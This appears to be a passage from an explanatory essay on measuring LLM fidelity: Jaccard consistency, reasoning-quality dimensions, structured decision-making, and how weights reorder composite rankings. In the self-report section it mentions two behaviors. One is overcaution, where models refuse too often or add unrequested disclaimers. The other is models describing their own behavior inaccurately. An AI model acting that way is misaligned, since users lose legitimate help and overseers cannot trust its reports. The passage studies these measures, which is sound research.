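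Average compliance was between 0.46 and 0.56 and seemed to depend on the number of constraints. Planning accuracy did not fall steadily as problems gained steps. DeepSeek had the highest accuracy at every length, with scores of 0.76 to 0.89. The model with the best task accuracy was also the least stable in its wording.

That last result is only weak evidence against a single fidelity score, because with three models, the best one on any measure has a one-in-three chance of ranking last on an unrelated measure. Bibra and colleagues call the pattern exploratory.

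A bigger problem is the measure of consistency, called Jaccard similarity:

similarity = distinct words in both answers / distinct words in either answer

It averaged about 0.27 between a model's answers to paraphrases of the same question. These invented pairs show how little that reveals about the conclusions:

| First answer | Second answer | Same conclusion | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel is fragile | The parcel is not fragile | No | 4/5 = 0.80 |
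| Yes, it is fragile | That parcel breaks easily | Yes | 0/8 = 0 |
| Fragile | The parcel is fragile | Yes | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The pair of answers that disagree scores highest. The answers in the last row differ only in length, so verbosity also affects the consistency score. A model with an average of 0.27 might contradict itself often or never.

GPT-4o's answers had a similarity of 0.512 to Gemini's, almost twice the average of 0.27 between one model's answers to two paraphrases of a question. If GPT-4o and Gemini answered the same prompts, the likely reason is that models repeat words from the question. The 0.27 would then partly reflect how much the paraphrases differed. Bibra and colleagues released the responses, and the questions are factual, so anyone could compare the answers' conclusions instead.

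### Six measures of reasoning

Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, tested more models and compared the answers themselves. They gave seven models 975 questions from four datasets and scored six dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of final answers that are right |
| Consistency | Agreement among three answers to the identical question |
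| Robustness | Accuracy on three rewordings of questions the model first got right |
| Local coherence | Whether neighboring steps in the reasoning contradict each other |
| Efficiency | Correctness weighed against the number of tokens |
| Stability | Similarity of the full reasoning across repeated runs |

For *N* questions with *K* answers each, where *y*ᵢₖ is the *k*-th answer to question *i*,

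consistency = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [2 / (*K*(*K* − 1))] Σₖ<ₗ 1[*y*ᵢₖ = *y*ᵢₗ]

This is the share of pairs of answers that match. If a model answers 12, 12 and 15, one of the three pairs matches and the question scores 1/3. Because the prompt never changes, this "consistency" measures how little random sampling changes the answer.

Robustness is closer to agreement between equivalent problems, although the answers must also be right. A program rewords each question in three ways, by replacing a word with a synonym, by reordering clauses, and by translating the question into French and back. Any rewording it can't produce counts as zero, so a question with no clauses to reorder can score at most 2/3, even if the model never changes its answer.

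Correctness, consistency, robustness and efficiency were strongly correlated with one another. Stability was moderately correlated with several of the other dimensions, and local coherence was not significantly correlated with any of them. Of the 15 pairs of dimensions, six had a correlation below 0.50. With 28 observations, a correlation normally has to exceed about 0.37 to be significant, so the five pairs that include local coherence must be among those six. Nine of the other ten pairs therefore had correlations of at least 0.50.

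Some of the agreement between these measures comes from their formulas, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that most of reasoning quality is one property. Şenol and colleagues warn that the definitions themselves link correctness to robustness and efficiency. Accuracy also limits how often a model can disagree with itself.

The 28 observations come from seven models tested on four datasets, so differences between the datasets can also create a correlation. Most models are wrong more often on harder questions, and their answers vary more. Correctness and consistency would then rise and fall together even if the more accurate models on each dataset were no more consistent than the rest. Correlations calculated within each dataset would avoid this problem, though with only seven models they would be imprecise.

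Local coherence may be a separate property, or it may just be poorly measured. A classifier decides whether each step contradicts the next, and Şenol and colleagues cite an earlier study in which scores from this kind of classifier correlated at most 0.453 with human judgments. A noisy measure won't correlate strongly with anything. The classifier also misses ordinary mistakes, such as the arithmetic error in "Three boxes of 14 eggs make 52 eggs. So there are 52 eggs", because the two steps don't contradict each other.

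The study doesn't test instruction following, and it covers length only as part of efficiency. Its results are therefore better evidence about whether the parts of reasoning go together than about whether fidelity is one property.

### Does a fixed structure make decisions steadier?

Correlations can't show whether improving one dimension would improve another. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* tests whether a required structure makes a model's decisions more consistent. The researchers gave 26 models Korean-language scenarios about decisions that students face. Before deciding, the models had to sort the information into facts, assumptions (heuristics, in the paper's terms) and emotional or evaluative signals.

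With this structure, repeated answers to the same scenario became more similar for 17 of 19 older models and all 12 newer ones. The paper reports a large combined effect of 1.09 standard deviations, but it also reports 1.18 for the older models and 3.08 for the newer ones. An average can't be lower than both of its parts, so the three figures must come from different calculations. This makes the direction of the effect more certain than its size.

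The researchers also measured how often a model reversed its decision after seeing its own previous answer. In the newer models, the structure reduced the reversal rate from 38.5% to 6.9%.

Format alone could produce some of this, because JSON answers with the same field names share a lot of text whatever the model decides. The researchers therefore ran a control with JSON but without the three categories, and they compared only the values inside the fields. The apparent benefit of JSON disappeared, but the benefit of sorting the information remained, at 2.24 standard deviations.

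A second control used a sham structure that did not distinguish between facts, assumptions and emotions. Structure alone accounted for about 45% of the gain in similarity, and the content of the categories accounted for the other 55%. JSON alone had no effect, but working through a set structure helped even when its categories were not the intended ones. Only the full method both made answers more similar and reduced reversals.

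The results also suggest that consistency is more than one property. Some models gave very similar answers in repeated runs but often reversed their decisions when shown an earlier answer. Reversal rates ranged from 1% to 85% across models, and a test that only repeats the prompt would miss this difference. A reversal isn't always a fault, since the second decision may be better.

### What models say about themselves

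Asking models how they behave would be easier than testing them. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about typical model behavior, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times.

The answers formed five factors, which are groups of items whose scores rise and fall together:

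- **Responsiveness:** adapts to the user and structures its answers
- **Deference:** stays within the request and withholds judgment
- **Guardedness:** is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests
- **Boldness:** is original, confident and opinionated
- **Verbosity:** adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help

Verbosity and staying within the request came out as separate factors, which might suggest that they are separate properties. But these factors describe only how models answer questions about themselves. To compare the answers with behavior, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to 20 ordinary prompts. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them, and three judge models rated them all. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

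| Factor | Self-description and human ratings | Self-description and judge models | Human ratings and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People's and judge models' ratings of how models behave agreed moderately well, but the models' self-descriptions were largely unrelated to either. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to the one from the direct statements.

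Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is about what one would expect from such noisy ratings if the true correlation were 0.71, but with 25 models the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-described verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (a correlation of 0.12). It better predicted how often a model offered further help (0.35). The factor itself changed considerably when Contreras left out OpenAI's four models.

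Judge models' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A test that relies on judge models to rate unneeded text therefore seems to measure mostly the length of the response, while people may also consider whether the text was useful. For responsiveness, the self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings, so a researcher who checked them only against judge models might have trusted them.

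### AA-PersonalityBench and other profiles

Some evaluators give each model a profile of several scores instead of one total. According to *AI Model Evaluations* by Artificial Analysis, the company's AA-PersonalityBench measures how models communicate rather than whether they are correct. Judges score 30 personality traits, which the company combines into 8 indexes. The test separately measures 21 characteristics of communication.

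Having both judged and measured scores is useful. If a judged trait closely follows a measured one, as verbosity followed word count in Contreras's study, the judged score adds little, and an index that included both would count length twice. If the two differ, someone can read the responses to find out why. The prompts are private, so developers can't easily train on them, but outsiders also can't check whether a long answer was appropriate.

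A profile is informative only if models differ. *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) reported scores for leading models on 144 traits and found that they all tended toward a systematic, methodical and analytical style, with little remorse or sycophancy. When models score nearly the same on a trait, their ranking mostly reflects noise. Correlations between such traits are also harder to find, even if the traits do go together.

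*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) uses judge models to describe each model along several axes, and finds that models' default personas cluster together. As *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* notes, those profiles come from single trials. They can't show which features would reappear in a second run.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

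To turn a profile into one score, someone has to choose weights. Here are two invented models with scores out of 100:

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 90 | 75 |
| Conciseness | 80 | 60 |
| Consistency | 60 | 90 |
| Average with equal weights | 76.7 | 75.0 |
| Average if consistency counts for half | 72.5 | 78.8 |

Model E leads when instruction following, conciseness and consistency each count for a third of the total. If the first two keep equal weights, Model F takes the lead once consistency counts for more than 36.8%.

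The order can change even if the weights stay the same. Excess length has no natural maximum, so an evaluator has to convert it to a score out of 100, for example with

conciseness = 100 × (1 − excess length / highest excess length in the comparison)

Suppose Model E writes 100 extra characters on average, Model F writes 200, and the wordiest model in the comparison writes 500. Their scores are then 80 and 60, as in the table. Adding a model that writes 1,000 extra characters raises their scores to 90 and 80. With equal weights, Model E's average is then 80.0 and Model F's is 81.7, so Model F takes the lead although neither model has changed. The efficiency measure used by Şenol and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it scales token counts by the lowest and highest in the current run. A fixed scale would prevent this, but someone would have to choose it.

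Equal weights also don't give each dimension equal influence. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in simulated conversations for behavior that helps or harms users. The best and worst models were 38.6 points apart on avoiding harmful behavior but 15.9 apart on helpful behavior. In an equally weighted average of the two, the first dimension could separate two models by up to 19.3 points and the second by up to 8.0, so avoiding harm would largely determine the ranking. Dividing each dimension's scores by their spread would even out the influence, but small and perhaps meaningless differences on one dimension would then count as much as large ones on another. The ImpactBench rankings changed with the choice of weights, the choice of tests and the age of the simulated users.

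Weights matter less when the dimensions are correlated. In the study by Şenol and colleagues, where most measures were strongly correlated, the ranking of the models changed little under different weights. The few reversals came when efficiency had a large weight, and were most pronounced among smaller open models.

The choice of tests can matter as much as the weight each one gets. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company replaced or upgraded several tests, and the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Harder tests can spread scores out, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean the old index overrated open models. Still, a reader who saw only the two gaps might think open models had suddenly fallen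 behind.

### The cases for one score and for a profile

A single score makes it easy to compare models. Someone choosing among dozens can't study 30 traits for each, and a long profile lets every developer advertise whichever result looks best. Artificial Analysis calls its Intelligence Index a "helpful synthesis" but acknowledges that it may not suit every use. An index can also draw attention to a quality that buyers would otherwise ignore. Because Artificial Analysis includes AA-Symmetry in its Decision Index, a model that changes its choice when the options move loses points in the headline ranking.

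Averaging several equally precise tests of the same property also gives a smaller error than using any one of them, provided their errors are independent, just as averaging over several wordings does. Comparing models on many separate traits, however, makes false differences more likely. If an evaluator compares two identical models on 30 traits at the usual 5% significance level, an average of 1.5 traits will appear to differ by chance.

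But averaging reduces error only if the tests measure the same thing. If they don't, the average leaves out differences that users need to know about. Users can't tell from Model E's score of 76.7 that the model contradicts itself on 40% of reworded questions. They also can't tell from the average whether improving a model on one measure made it worse on another, as when training on program checks raised constraint satisfaction but lowered the quality of the answers.

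The evidence favors reporting overall fidelity as a profile of separate scores. The strong correlations are between reasoning measures calculated from the same answers and partly with the same formulas, and no study described here shows that instruction following, conciseness and consistency correlate with one another. A short profile with three or four scores would avoid most of the problems of a long one. It can also include a total if readers can trace it back to its parts. ImpactBench does this with an "AI Nutrition Label" that links its scores to the underlying measures and conversations.

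Another option is to report the share of requests on which the response passes every test, like the all-constraints pass rate. This needs no weights, but someone still has to decide how much excess length counts as a failure. All the tests would also have to use the same requests.

For a particular application, the costs of failure can supply the weights:

expected cost = Σ failure rate × cost of that failure

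Suppose the scores for instruction following and consistency are pass rates, and extra text costs almost nothing. In software that fills a database, a broken format might cost $1 to repair and an inconsistent answer $0.20. Model E would then cost 0.10 × $1 + 0.40 × $0.20 = $0.18 per request, and Model F would cost $0.27. In a service that advises tenants, a broken format might cost $0.05 and an inconsistent answer $1. Model E would then cost about $0.41 per request and Model F about $0.11, so the better choice depends on the job.
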